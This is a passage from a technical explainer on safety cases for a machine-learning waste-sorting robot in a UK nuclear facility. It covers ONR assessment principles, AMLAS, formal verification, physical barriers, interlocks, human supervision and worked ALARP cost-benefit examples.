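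The team must therefore rely mainly on testing from the outside, and ONR sets conditions for statistical tests. The system must start each test in the same state, and somebody must be able to judge whether the result was right. A frozen network that processes each photograph separately easily meets the first condition. ONR also limits statistical testing to systems that act on demand, so a licensee that wants to count each pick as a demand will have to justify that choice.

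Adelard argues that someone must label or review each test case, and that this will not be practical on a large scale. Whether that matters depends on how many cases the claim requires. At ten seconds each, one person could label 30,000 photographs in about 83 hours, or two working weeks, but 30 million would take about 50 working years. Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer, which a licensee might use instead of human review. Adelard finds little evidence that these scores match the real chance of being right and advises against relying on them in operation.

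ONR allows a licensee to make up for weaknesses in production with *compensating activities* that target the particular weakness. For a network with no traceable design, the obvious activity is more testing. But testing is also most of what remains of the independent leg, and ONR wants any technique used for both purposes to be suitably different in each. If the licensee uses one set of 30,000 photographs both to compensate for the weakness and as the independent check, it counts the same evidence twice. Different people would have to collect a second set, ideally of different waste.

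ONR's rule about finding many faults also needs adapting, because a network is expected to make some errors and the independent team will always find some. A sensible substitute would be to compare the error rate the team measures with the rate the vendor reports. If the vendor reports that the network misses 5% of batteries, the team should expect about 25 misses in 500. Sixty would suggest a problem with the vendor's data or tests, and the licensee should then reopen the production leg, as it would for conventional software.

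### AMLAS

The most complete attempt to say what good production looks like for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and others at the University of York published in 2021. It covers the learned component, while SACE, also from York, covers the whole robot. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for an argument and a list of the evidence to put into it. For the sorting robot they might go like this:

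1. Scoping. The team describes the network's role and identifies the system safety requirements it must help to meet. Keeping batteries out of the press is one, and the separate detector takes most of that burden.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns this into something developers can test. It sets requirements for performance (find 95% of batteries) and for robustness (still find them when the lens is dirty or a lamp has dimmed).
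3. Data management. The team decides what would make the images relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explains any shortfall. It collects one set for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification, which the developers never see.
4. Model learning. The developers choose a type of network, train it and test it, and keep a log of their choices. A reviewer can later ask why they preferred a large network to a smaller one that was easier to analyse.
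5. Model verification. People independent of the developers test the network on the third set of images. They may also try to prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Model deployment. The team installs the network in the robot, tests the two together in realistic situations, and records the kinds of error that the rest of the system will have to tolerate.

A bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the network misses coin-shaped batteries, the cause may be too few images of them in stage 3, or a requirement in stage 2 written without small batteries in mind.

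AMLAS fits ONR's two legs reasonably well. Its first four stages resemble production excellence, and the fifth resembles independent confidence building, although ONR wants the team doing this work to be independent of the supplier and not just of the developers. AMLAS also lets the licensee trace a requirement to a set of images and then to a test result, instead of to a line of code. This is a real improvement on having only accuracy scores.

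It does not specify how much evidence is enough. Two teams could follow all six stages and complete every template, one with 2,000 verification images and the other with 200,000. The inspector still has to judge whether the images support the claim, and the arithmetic of clean trials applies to stage 5 as to any other test.

### Proving the decisions

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) suggests relying less on the learned component. Three of its six authors worked for ONR, though the white paper offers advice to developers and has no regulatory force. It distinguishes a robot's executive decisions, about what to do next, from its interpretation of sensor data. It recommends making the decisions as open to verification as possible, which favours explicit rules, and using opaque machine learning only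 where necessary. In practice that mostly means perception, although the paper does not forbid it elsewhere. It advises against letting a learned classifier drive a motor directly. A simpler component, called a "governor", should check the classifier's output first.

In the sorting robot, the network would report what it sees and a separate program would decide what to do. One rule might be: if the arm is holding an item classed as a battery, the battery container is open and the set-down point is clear, lower the item. Suppose the program knows only five things:

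- the class of the item, with six possible values
- which container is open, with five (one of the four, or none)
- the stage of the arm's cycle, with eight
- whether the set-down point is clear, with two
- whether the operator has pressed stop, with two

There are 6 × 5 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 960 combinations. A model checker can go through all of them, and every permitted step between them, to confirm that the program never lowers an item classed as a battery into the container for the press. No test with photographs could be exhaustive. The proof is possible because the program works from the network's conclusions and never handles the pixels.

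The proof relies on how the network classes each item. If the network mistakes a battery for a glove, the program will send it to the press without breaking any rule. At the earlier 5% error rate, that could still happen ten times a year. The proof rules out accidents caused by bad decisions based on good information, but not those caused by bad information. Bad information is the much larger source of accidents for this robot, because its decisions are simple but its images are complex. A robot that plans its own inspection route through a building would benefit more from the method.

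Luckcuck and colleagues also warn of a "reality gap" between the model and the world. The model might represent a closed gripper as holding an item that has slipped out, or a set-down point as clear because it was clear two seconds ago. Engineers can reduce the gap by stating what must be true before and after each task (before lowering, the gripper holds an item; afterwards, it is empty) and having the robot check these conditions as it works. The checking software may itself contain bugs, and for a larger program the number of combinations can exceed what the computer can handle.

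For these reasons the white paper recommends combining proof with simulation and physical tests, so that each can expose errors in the others. Simulation may be more useful here than expected. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Sotiropoulos and others used a crude simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs a robot had shown in a field test. However, they already knew which bugs to look for, and finding new ones would be harder.

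The paper still calls for developers to estimate the network's worst-case misclassification rate and its sensitivity to small changes in the image. It also calls for evidence that the network gives the same answer for two pictures that look the same to a person. Researchers have formally defined this property and have some methods for proving it, which affect how much anyone can claim for a learned component.

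### How much reliability anyone can claim

Adelard concluded in March 2026 that a learned component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. It attributes this to the lack of a clear definition of correct behaviour and the limits of testing, which it calls "effectively insurmountable with the currently available technologies" for all but the simplest applications. In its summary, Adelard instead says that nobody can *show* that learned components meet the levels expected of conventional technology.

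The argument supports the second wording better than the first. Adelard's reasoning does not rule out that a particular network could make as few dangerous errors as a good conventional program. The distinction makes no difference to a safety case written today, because a licensee gets credit only for what it can demonstrate. But it means better methods of analysis could overturn the finding, even if networks themselves did not improve.

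The finding also matters less for weaker reliability claims. ONR caps claims for conventional software at 1 in 10,000, and a network is currently unlikely to match that. For a class 3 claim of 1 in 100, the licensee needs only 459 independent trials without a failure for 99% confidence, though the trials must still resemble the real work. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, Adelard's 2021 report for ONR, lists conservative Bayesian inference among the ways of increasing a reliability claim. It found that ONR's principles are strong but that the guidance beneath them would need interpreting for machine learning.

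Mathematical proof can provide limited assurance about a neural network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, over whole ranges of input. Those networks take five numbers as input, whereas a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000. Without a rule for which photographs show a battery, there is also no equivalent statement to prove. For image networks, researchers usually prove something more local, for example that no change of less than 1% in the brightness of any pixel will alter the answer for one given photograph. This rules out a cliff edge close to that photograph, but it does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not extend to a photograph of a different battery.

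Adelard suggests in its route map that ONR consider finer-grained claims and "property-based approaches" in place of the two legs. It has not worked the idea out, but the sorting robot shows roughly what it could involve. Rather than one claim that the network is reliable, the licensee might make several:

- The network's output is always one of the permitted classes (code analysis could prove this).
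- Small changes in brightness do not alter its answer on the test images (local proofs, or tests).
- It finds at least 95% of the batteries in this building's waste (statistical trials).
- The training images include every type of battery in the site's records (an audit of the data).

Each claim gets the kind of evidence that suits it, and a reader can see which claims are weak. This seems a better use of a licensee's effort than trying to fill in a form designed for readable code. But a robot may have all four properties and still be unsafe. Somebody has to argue that no important property is missing, and that argument is incomplete in the same way as a list of faults. Adelard makes a similar point about general principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, which a system can satisfy without being safe.

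A more cautious option is to claim no reliability for the network. Advice in the trade magazine Operations Engineer is to set an AI component's probability of failure to 1 where the consequences could be significant, until better techniques exist. Taken literally, this means assuming that all 20,000 of the robot's picks each year strike the barrier. To keep releases to one in 500 years, the barrier could then fail only once in 10 million blows. That would be hard to claim for a switch or a brake. It is more plausible for a steel wall thick enough to withstand the arm's hardest blow, because the number of blows matters little apart from wear.

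## Limiting harm with barriers and independent protection

If a licensee claims less for the network, it has to claim more for the equipment around it. Nuclear engineers often work this way, because they expect any component to fail sometimes and add further protection for when it does. But a device that stops every robot movement its designers thought of may still fail to stop others.

### Defence in depth

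Defence in depth means having several independent barriers, so that if one fails, the next can still prevent or limit the harm. ONR describes five levels in its draft SAPs. The last column shows how the sorting cell could provide each level.

| Level | Purpose | In the sorting cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through good design | A gripper and a network that suit the waste |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Software that limits speed and keeps to approved routes |
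| 3 | Stop faults from becoming accidents | A limiter that cuts power to the arm |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and reduce any release | Sealed walls and filtered ventilation |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Evacuation and medical help |

ONR wants reliable barriers early in this sequence, so that safety depends less on the later ones, but the sorting robot's least reliable part, the network, is at level 1. In *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), a guide for inspectors, ONR accepts that strong early barriers are not always practicable. The systems that control normal operation are often too complex to justify to a high standard, so protective equipment at level 3 usually has to meet the strictest requirements. Inspectors then consider whether the balance between the levels is reasonable. A licensee can use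 the same reasoning for a robot.

Under the guide, engineers first state each safety function, such as "keep the dust in the cans", without saying how anyone will do it. They then put the function in Category A, B or C, according to how bad a failure would be and how often the plant will need the function. They choose equipment and give it a class only after this. The main equipment is Class 1 for a Category A function and Class 2 for a Category B function. This order discourages engineers from choosing a category to suit a device they already have in mind.

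The class indicates how reliable the equipment should be. The pfd should be between 0.1 and 0.01 for Class 3, between 0.01 and 0.001 for Class 2, and between 0.001 and 0.00001 for Class 1, although ONR's cap of 0.0001 still applies to software. For equipment that runs continuously, the same numbers give the permitted failures per year.

The quotas set earlier allow the network two hazardous movements a year, 20 times the highest rate for Class 3. The safety case therefore gives it no credit as protection and treats its errors as initiating events. This is not unusual, since ONR recognises that failures of safety-related equipment can start fault sequences. An inspector might object that a component's tendency to cause faults is a reason to raise its class. The licensee would have to answer that the protection can cope with two such faults a year, and would need evidence that the rate is that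 low.

Adelard describes two ways a safety case can rely on the system around a learned component. The system may be able to tolerate anything the component does, as when a steel wall separates the arm from the cans. Alternatively, other equipment, such as a limiter, may step in before a bad output causes harm. Both are forms of independent protection, which limits harm without relying on the component. Adelard notes that a system that tolerates every output would be just as safe with a random number generator in control, so the licensee must show separately that the component is worth having. Anderson and Dennis add that autonomy does not always require new protection, because the existing protection may be enough.

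### From removing the hazard to watching the robot

ONR most prefers a design that eliminates the hazard, which it calls "inherently safe". Next comes passive protection, which needs no power, moving parts or signal, then equipment that starts automatically, then equipment that a person must start, and finally procedures. A licensee may still add weaker measures to stronger ones. The options for the sorting cell are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest.

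| Protection | What it needs to sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazardous material | Nothing while the arm runs | Somebody leaves a can behind |
| Limit force and speed physically | Nothing | The arm crushes a can slowly, or a technician fits a stronger motor |
| Fence the area | Nothing | The load reaches over the fence or through a gap |
| Hardwired interlock | One simple quantity, such as position or force | A contact sticks, or the quantity is a poor guide to the danger |
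| Conventional software monitor | Several quantities, such as speed, position and length of load | The program has a bug or works from wrong data |
| Second learned monitor | Images or other complex data | It makes the same mistakes as the first network |
| Supervisor | Whatever the cameras and alarms show | The person reacts late or trusts the robot too much |

If the cans leave the cell before the arm starts, no movement of the arm can break one. The same approach would work for the batteries if the site stored the container meant for the press instead of pressing it. This would take more space, but the network's errors could no longer cause a fire in the press.

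Physical limits are the next best choice when the cans have to stay. With the moving mass of 45 kg assumed earlier, a gearbox that limits the arm to 1 m/s would limit the blow to 22.5 joules, less than half of what a can withstands. A slow arm could still crush a can by pressing on it, so the designers would also need a clutch that slips above a certain force. If the arm dropped a 5 kg valve from one metre above the cans, the valve would land with about 50 joules. A stop that prevents the arm from lifting anything more than half a metre above the cans would halve that energy.

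A fence protects the cans from blows that these limits would not prevent. However, somebody has to bring cans in and take them out, so the fence needs a door with an interlock that stops the arm when the door opens. A passive barrier can therefore depend on a switch at its weakest point.

An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds, and a hardwired interlock does this with switches and relays instead of software. Engineers usually wire it so that the motors run only while current flows through the relay, which means a broken wire stops the arm. The most important choice is what the interlock senses. ONR wants a safety system to measure the dangerous quantity directly, or at least something with a known relationship to it. Here that quantity is the distance between a can and the nearest part of the arm or its load. Switches on the arm's joints give that distance only when the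 gripper is empty, because they cannot detect a load such as a pipe sticking half a metre out of the gripper.

A light curtain, a row of beams that trips when anything blocks it, would detect the pipe as well as the arm. It has to be far enough from the cans for the arm to stop before reaching them. If the relay and brakes take 0.1 seconds to act, and the brakes then slow the arm at 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 200 mm to stop. At the motors' full speed of 2 m/s, it needs 600 mm. A cramped cell may therefore have room for a light curtain only because the gearbox limits the arm's speed.

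A conventional software monitor can apply more complicated rules, such as a lower speed for longer items. It can also check a planned movement in a simulation before the arm starts. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they watch:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions suit the network. A light meter can tell whether a lamp has failed, but no simple instrument can tell whether today's waste resembles the training images. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.
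- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the network, such as a low confidence score. The score usually comes from the network itself, so an error can affect both the answer and the score.
- A behaviour monitor checks what the network asks the arm to do. It suits the sorting robot best, because engineers can define a forbidden region around the cans far more easily than they can define a battery.

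Some errors are too subtle for conventional software to detect. Adelard suggests that a simpler learned model, such as a decision tree that people can follow, could check the main network's decisions and veto unsafe ones. It proposes this where the consequences of failure are tolerable, for instance because the system has a safe state. The two models may still make the same mistakes, as two battery detectors may. Engineers can train the second model on different images or in a different order, but nobody can predict how different its errors will be. Adding more monitors does not easily solve this, because ONR does not normally accept two Class 2 systems in place of one Class 1 system.

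### Hazardous movements that the protection misses

Suppose the cell has no room for a wall, and the licensee relies on a limiter that cuts power to the arm and on the cell's containment. The limiter has a pfd of 0.001, at the reliable end of Class 2. The sealed walls and filtered ventilation fail to hold the dust 1 time in 100. If every hazardous movement would otherwise break a can, the expected number of releases a year is

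2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000 years. That is a hundred times better than the quota of one in 500 years.

This calculation assumes that the limiter can recognise every hazardous movement. Suppose it relies on joint switches and cannot recognise the 5% of hazardous movements in which a long item hits a can while the arm itself stays clear. The limiter may be in perfect order, but it fails every time in those cases. If *u* is the share it cannot recognise, its overall chance of failing to stop a hazardous movement is

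*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.001

If *u* is 0.05, this comes to 0.05095. The cell would then have about 0.001 releases a year (2 × 0.05095 × 0.01), roughly fifty times as many as before.

| Hazardous movements the limiter cannot recognise | Releases a year | One release in about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.00004 | 25,000 years |
| 1% | 0.00022 | 4,500 years |
| 5% | 0.00102 | 980 years |
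| 20% | 0.00402 | 250 years |

A more reliable limiter would hardly help. Reducing its pfd from 0.001 to 0.0001 would lower the rate with a 5% gap only from 0.00102 to 0.00100. A pfd of 0.001 is a poor guide to the protection provided unless the limiter can recognise about 99.9% of hazardous movements.

With a 5% gap, the cell still meets the quota, but only because the containment works without recognising anything. Without the containment, the cell would have a release about every ten years. The containment's failure rate of 1 in 100 needs checking for the same reason. A long pipe that the limiter misses might also damage a ventilation duct as it swings. If the containment failed in 1 in 10 of those cases, they alone would cause a release every 100 years.

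The licensee therefore still has a problem with behaviours it cannot list, because the limiter may not catch them all. It no longer needs to know every way the network can misread an image, but it does need to know what share of the resulting hazardous movements the limiter will catch. That share is very hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the limiter recognises at least 95% of hazardous movements, engineers would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. At two hazardous movements a year, that would take about 30 years. Engineers could stage the movements themselves, but the tests would cover only the kinds they had thought of.

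Protection is better when its coverage can be worked out from its geometry. A light curtain in front of the cans reacts to anything that crosses it, whatever the cause. The engineers then need a list of ways into the space around the cans, such as over the top beam, under the lowest one, or between two beams if the object is a thin wire. The list is short enough for an inspector to check by probing a mock-up with a stick.

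### When stopping does not make the robot safe

The calculation also assumes that cutting the power leaves the cell safe. The sorting robot's safe state is a stationary arm with its gripper closed, but this is not safe if the gripper is holding a burning battery. Stopping the arm may leave the fire over other waste, opening the gripper may drop the battery among the cans, and letting the arm carry on leaves the network in control. Adelard notes that any monitor needs a recovery strategy as well as a way to detect trouble. The designers could place a steel tray of sand within easy reach of every approved route and give the operator a separate control that moves the arm there slowly. In its draft SAPs, ONR calls for analysis of the unsafe ways a system could fail where designers cannot make it fail safely. It also prefers plant that deteriorates slowly, because people then have time to recover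 it.

Stopping can also be dangerous. When the brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², a gripper holding a 5 kg item has to resist 25 newtons on top of the item's weight of 49 newtons. If it holds the item only by friction, an emergency stop may throw the item at the cans. Gentler braking would prevent this but lengthen the stopping distance, so the light curtain would have to move further from the cans. The engineers therefore have to choose the brakes, the gripper and the position of the curtain together.

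A monitor that uses the robot's own camera can also be misled by the same fault as the network. If dirt on the lens hides a can, the network may put down a valve there and the monitor may approve it. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and adding copies of the same device does not prevent it. If the shared lens accounts for one hazardous movement in ten, the monitor will miss at least 10% of hazardous movements. Anderson and Dennis define a guard as independent of the control system in its sensors, logic and actuators. For the sorting cell, this suggests a light curtain or force sensor instead of a second program reading the same images, and brakes that work without the robot's controller.

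Tight limits can prevent the robot from doing its job. Suppose the lids of the cans give way under a force of 40 newtons. A clutch that slips at 40 newtons would protect them, but the arm could then lift only about 4 kg, not the 5 kg items on the tray. Adelard describes this as a mismatch between the region where the system is safe and the region where it is effective. No clutch setting would protect the lids and still let the arm lift the 5 kg items, so the licensee would have to change something else, perhaps the strength of the lids.

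False alarms can have the same effect. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of picks, it will stop the arm 200 times in a year when the arm makes only two hazardous movements. Operators may learn to restart the arm without looking. ONR wants unnecessary trips kept to a minimum and strict control over switching off safety systems. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which covers discussions with industry about using AI to sort waste, recommends starting with strict controls where the AI's reliability is very uncertain. Operators can then use early experience to learn how often the system is wrong in each direction and remove controls that prove unnecessary. This works only if the designers make those controls adjustable from the start.

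### What a supervisor can do

An operator watching the arm would see a hazardous movement about once every 125 working days. The movement might last less than a second, since an arm moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in half a second. ONR's draft calls for automatic protection against fast faults. For power reactors, it adds that no critical safety function should normally need human action for about 30 minutes after a fault. Although a sorting cell is not a reactor, its safety case would be hard to defend if it relied on someone pressing a button within half a second. ONR also expects licensees to classify human actions in much the same way as equipment, so the licensee would have to justify relying on the button press.

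A driving-simulator experiment supports this caution. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those with another task took longer. Pressing a stop button is simpler than taking over a car, so operators should be faster. But even at the software's limit of 0.25 m/s, the arm would travel almost half a metre in 1.9 seconds.

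People also stop checking automation that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. Participants noticed about 33% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring was their only task, which is a good reason not to give the cell's operator other work. But malfunctions in the experiment were far more frequent than one in 10,000 picks, and a dedicated operator may still lose concentration over several months.

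Asking the operator to approve each pick would remove the time pressure but not the over-trust. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that prompted them. When the computer did not prompt them about an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for people without the computer. Many users also followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments showed it was wrong. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, filled a corridor with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

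Few of these participants had training comparable to a nuclear operator's, so the percentages may not apply to a licensed site. But even trained operators cannot spot every error, and Adelard warns against assuming that they will intervene when a wrong answer looks plausible. It also cites the concern that organisations use a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

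Supervisors are more useful where they have time and a separate source of information. Adelard considers human approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI. It also suggests letting a person make the decision and having the AI raise an alert when its output differs. In the sorting cell, this would suit the container for the press, because the container can wait for hours. An operator could examine an X-ray of the closed container before seeing the network's list of its contents, and open the container if the X-ray didn't match the list.

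## Arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable

The licensee could always add another barrier around the sorting robot, such as a second light curtain, a thicker cover over the cans, or an operator who approves every pick. The law does not require every precaution that is physically possible, so the safety case has to explain why the licensee did not add more.

### Weighing risk against sacrifice

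The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when an unsupported stretch of roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much, and lost. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer may leave a precaution out only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

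The word "grossly" means that an employer may have to adopt a safety measure even when it costs more than the harm it prevents. If a barrier costs £1.1 million and prevents £1 million of harm, the employer would normally have to build it, although an ordinary investor would reject it.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors issued in October 2025, bases the test on two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? The dutyholder can count both the price of equipment and lost profit as costs, but must not inflate either. If fitting a barrier takes four days and the cell was already due to close for three of them, only one day's lost work counts. A dutyholder can't justify leaving out the barrier by saying it can't afford it, because ONR applies the same standard whatever a dutyholder's resources.

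No court has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested at the public inquiry into Sizewell B. For risks to workers, he proposed a factor of up to three, so that a precaution could cost as much as three times its benefit and still be required. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, used a minimum of one for risks in the middle range and mentioned ten as a possible maximum, but did not specify how the factor should rise between them.

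*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) says the nuclear industry uses a disproportion factor of ten at ONR's basic safety level and one at its basic safety objective. These figures are conventions, and a court could choose different ones.

### What the tolerability bands decide

HSE developed the bands after the Sizewell B inquiry recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. An *unacceptable* risk is one that society would not normally put up with, whatever the benefits. A *broadly acceptable* risk is comparable with those people accept in daily life, such as crossing a road. A *tolerable* risk lies between the two, and people accept it in return for a benefit, provided that somebody keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's basic safety levels and objectives mark the two boundaries.

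The earlier estimate for the sorting cell, one release in about 1,000 years, falls between ONR's two boundaries for an accident of that size, so the risk is in the tolerable band.

Because the ALARP duty applies in every band, a licensee should probably fit a £50 bracket that further reduces a broadly acceptable risk, even though an inspector is unlikely to ask for it. Conversely, an old building's risk may remain unacceptable even after the licensee has done everything reasonably practicable, and ONR may then want the operation stopped.

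### Good practice first

Most ALARP arguments need no calculations. ONR starts with relevant good practice, meaning the established controls that normally satisfy the law in similar circumstances. A licensee that adopts them usually has little more to prove. ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires.

Among sources of good practice, approved codes of practice carry the most weight because they have a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by other written standards and then unwritten industry practice. As with the SAPs, a licensee may take a different approach if the result is as safe.

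For the sorting robot, good practice covers the equipment around the network much better than the network itself. Engineers have decades of experience with shielded cells, filtered ventilation, interlocks and remotely operated arms. Adelard found that the standards for machine learning are too new to establish what is good enough. This gives a licensee another reason to rely on barriers, since inspectors already accept the argument for them.

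Even familiar equipment may not be *relevant* good practice. Factories normally put industrial robots behind interlocked fences to keep people away from the arm. In the sorting cell, there are no people to keep out while the arm is running, and the fence has to keep the arm and its load away from the cans. A factory standard might therefore set the wrong height for the fence, even if it sets the right reliability for the door switch.

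In novel cases, ONR treats good practice as a starting point for a more detailed argument. The licensee then has to compare options, beginning with the safest, and choose the safest one that is reasonably practicable. The comparison should include partial measures and combinations of measures, and consider the whole life of the plant. Cost-benefit analysis comes only after this, as a supplement to the engineering argument. ONR doesn't expect it in most cases and doesn't accept it as the only argument.

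### Four ways of sorting the waste

Suppose 400,000 items are waiting in an old building, and clearing them at 20,000 a year would take 20 years. While they remain there, the building has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a release similar to the one in the cell. The plant that supplies the cell and removes the sorted waste can handle up to 60,000 items a year. The doses below are yearly totals for all workers in normal operation. All the figures are invented.

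| Option | Yearly dose | Time to finish | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in protective clothing | 200 mSv | 20 years | Radiation, cuts and dust in the lungs |
| Remote control | 5 mSv, from repairs | 20 years on one shift, or under 7 on three | A tired operator hits a can |
| Fixed program | 5 mSv, from repairs | Cannot finish alone | The arm closes on an item that has moved |
| Learned robot | 5 mSv, from repairs | Under 7 years | Movements that nobody predicted, and batteries in the press |

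Sorting by hand is easy to reject. Protective clothing keeps contamination off the skin but does little to stop penetrating radiation. At least ten people would have to share the 200 mSv to stay within the legal limit of 20 mSv each. At a fatal cancer risk of 1 in 20,000 per mSv, the whole job would be expected to cause 0.2 deaths. The robot's possible accidents add very little by comparison, since one release of 30 mSv in 1,000 years averages 0.03 mSv a year.

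All three machines avoid this dose, so avoiding it cannot justify choosing the learned robot over the other two. A fixed program cannot sort mixed waste on its own, so the choice is between remote control and the learned robot.

The robot's speed lowers the risk of a release from the old building, because the waste spends less time there. Sorting 20,000 items a year leaves a 4% chance of a release before the building is empty, and sorting 60,000 a year reduces that to about 1.3%. But the robot's 400,000 picks add about a 2% chance of a release in the cell, and working faster does not reduce this because the number of hazardous movements stays the same. The total is about 3.3%, a little lower than with remote control on one shift.

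But the licensee could also run remote control on three shifts. The work would finish just as soon, and the risk would be about 1.3% plus whatever the operators' mistakes added. The licensee therefore needs to know how often remote operators hit things. If they hit things much less often than the robot does, the licensee can choose the robot only by showing that remote control would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth.

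Remote control would take about 33,300 hours of operators' time at five minutes an item, while supervising the robot would take about 6,700 hours at a minute a pick. At £40 an hour, the robot would save £1.07 million. If operators made no hazardous movements, remote control would avoid an expected 0.02 releases, worth £400,000 at £20 million a release. The robot's saving is only 2.7 times the value of the added risk, which is within Locke's factor of three for workers, so the licensee would probably have to use remote control. The cost of training, testing and justifying the network would reduce the saving further.

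Better protection around the robot would make it easier to justify. If £400,000 of extra equipment cut releases in the cell by nine-tenths, the robot would still save £670,000, and using remote control instead would avoid a risk valued at only £40,000. The licensee could then spend about £550,000 on the network before the saving fell to three times the value of the added risk. The millions going into Auto-SAS suggest that this is not much for a first system, although they pay for more than a network. A learned robot is also easier to justify where a site cannot recruit enough remote operators, or where several cells can share the development cost.

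The licensee can count faster clean-up as a benefit only where it reduces a risk on its own premises. If another company owned the old building, ONR would exclude that benefit from the ALARP balance, but could consider it when deciding what regulatory action to take. For its own old waste, a licensee must compare the temporary risk of dealing with the waste against the risk of leaving it alone. ONR typically rejects arguments for delay based only on the temporary risk or on the lower discounted cost of doing the work later.

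### The £400,000 barrier

The extra protection could be a light curtain that detects long items as well as the arm. Without it, the limiter fails to recognise 5% of hazardous movements and the cell has about 0.001 releases a year. If the curtain cut the unrecognised share to about 0.4%, the rate would fall to 0.0001. Over 20 years at £20 million a release, the benefit is

(0.001 − 0.0001) × 20 × £20,000,000 = £360,000

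The curtain's £400,000 cost is 1.1 times its £360,000 benefit. This is not grossly disproportionate by any of the usual factors for a risk in the tolerable band, so the licensee should install the curtain. Discounting future benefits at 3.5% a year would reduce the benefit to about £256,000 and raise the ratio to 1.6, still well below three.

The result is much more sensitive to the network's error rate. The 0.001 figure assumes two hazardous movements a year, which is the 95% upper confidence limit after 30,000 picks without one. The true number could be much lower, or higher if the waste changes. The table gives the results if the curtain always removes nine-tenths of the releases.

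| Releases a year without the curtain | Benefit over 20 years | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | £360,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.00033 | £120,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | £36,000 | 11 |

In the last row, the cost is eleven times the benefit, more than any of the suggested factors allows, so the verdict may reverse. The third row is perhaps the most awkward, because it shows that the same successful trial can support either answer. It uses the average error rate worked out earlier for a robot with 30,000 clean picks, about one in 30,000. The licensee has an arguable case for leaving out the curtain if it uses this average, but must buy the curtain if it uses the cautious bound.

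Cost-benefit analysis normally uses averages, and the average should include the chance that the trial was misleading. Suppose the licensee is 90% sure that releases would occur at only 0.0001 a year, but sees a 10% chance that a change in the waste would make them a hundred times more frequent. The average is then 0.00109 a year and the benefit of the curtain is £392,000, so a small chance of being badly wrong about the network restores nearly all the curtain's value.

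The licensee could try to settle the question with more testing. To show at 95% confidence that the network makes no more than one hazardous movement in 100,000 picks, it would need 300,000 picks without any, which would take about seven months of continuous work in a mock-up. The curtain may be cheaper, and it would still be useful after the network was retrained.

A dose of 30 mSv carries a risk of death of about 0.0015, and HSE valued preventing one death at £1.65 million in 2008, so the expected harm to the operator is worth about £2,500. Nearly all the rest of the £20 million must be clean-up, damage and lost work. HSE allowed chemical companies to include such losses among the benefits of a precaution. ONR says it is usually appropriate to include clean-up where there is an off-site impact, so it is open to argument whether to include it for a release that stays in the building. If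 the licensee counted only the operator's dose, the benefit of the curtain over 20 years would be about £45. The choice of which losses to count therefore affects the benefit far more than any plausible error in the network's failure rate.

For these reasons the calculation can only support a decision. ONR expects the licensee to vary the uncertain figures and show whether the answer changes. ONR also doesn't allow the licensee to use cost-benefit analysis to justify poor engineering or to replace relevant good practice with something less safe. If light curtains of this kind were already good practice for similar cells, the licensee would have to install one or provide something equivalent, and could not use the 11 in the last row as a reason not to.

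### Whether the system has become too cautious

The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 to find ways of delivering nuclear projects faster and at lower cost without weakening safety. Its chair, the economist John Fingleton, concluded that ALARP sometimes leads dutyholders and inspectors to keep reducing risks that are already tiny, because they concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". The taskforce's interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) had found the UK system generally effective in securing safety.

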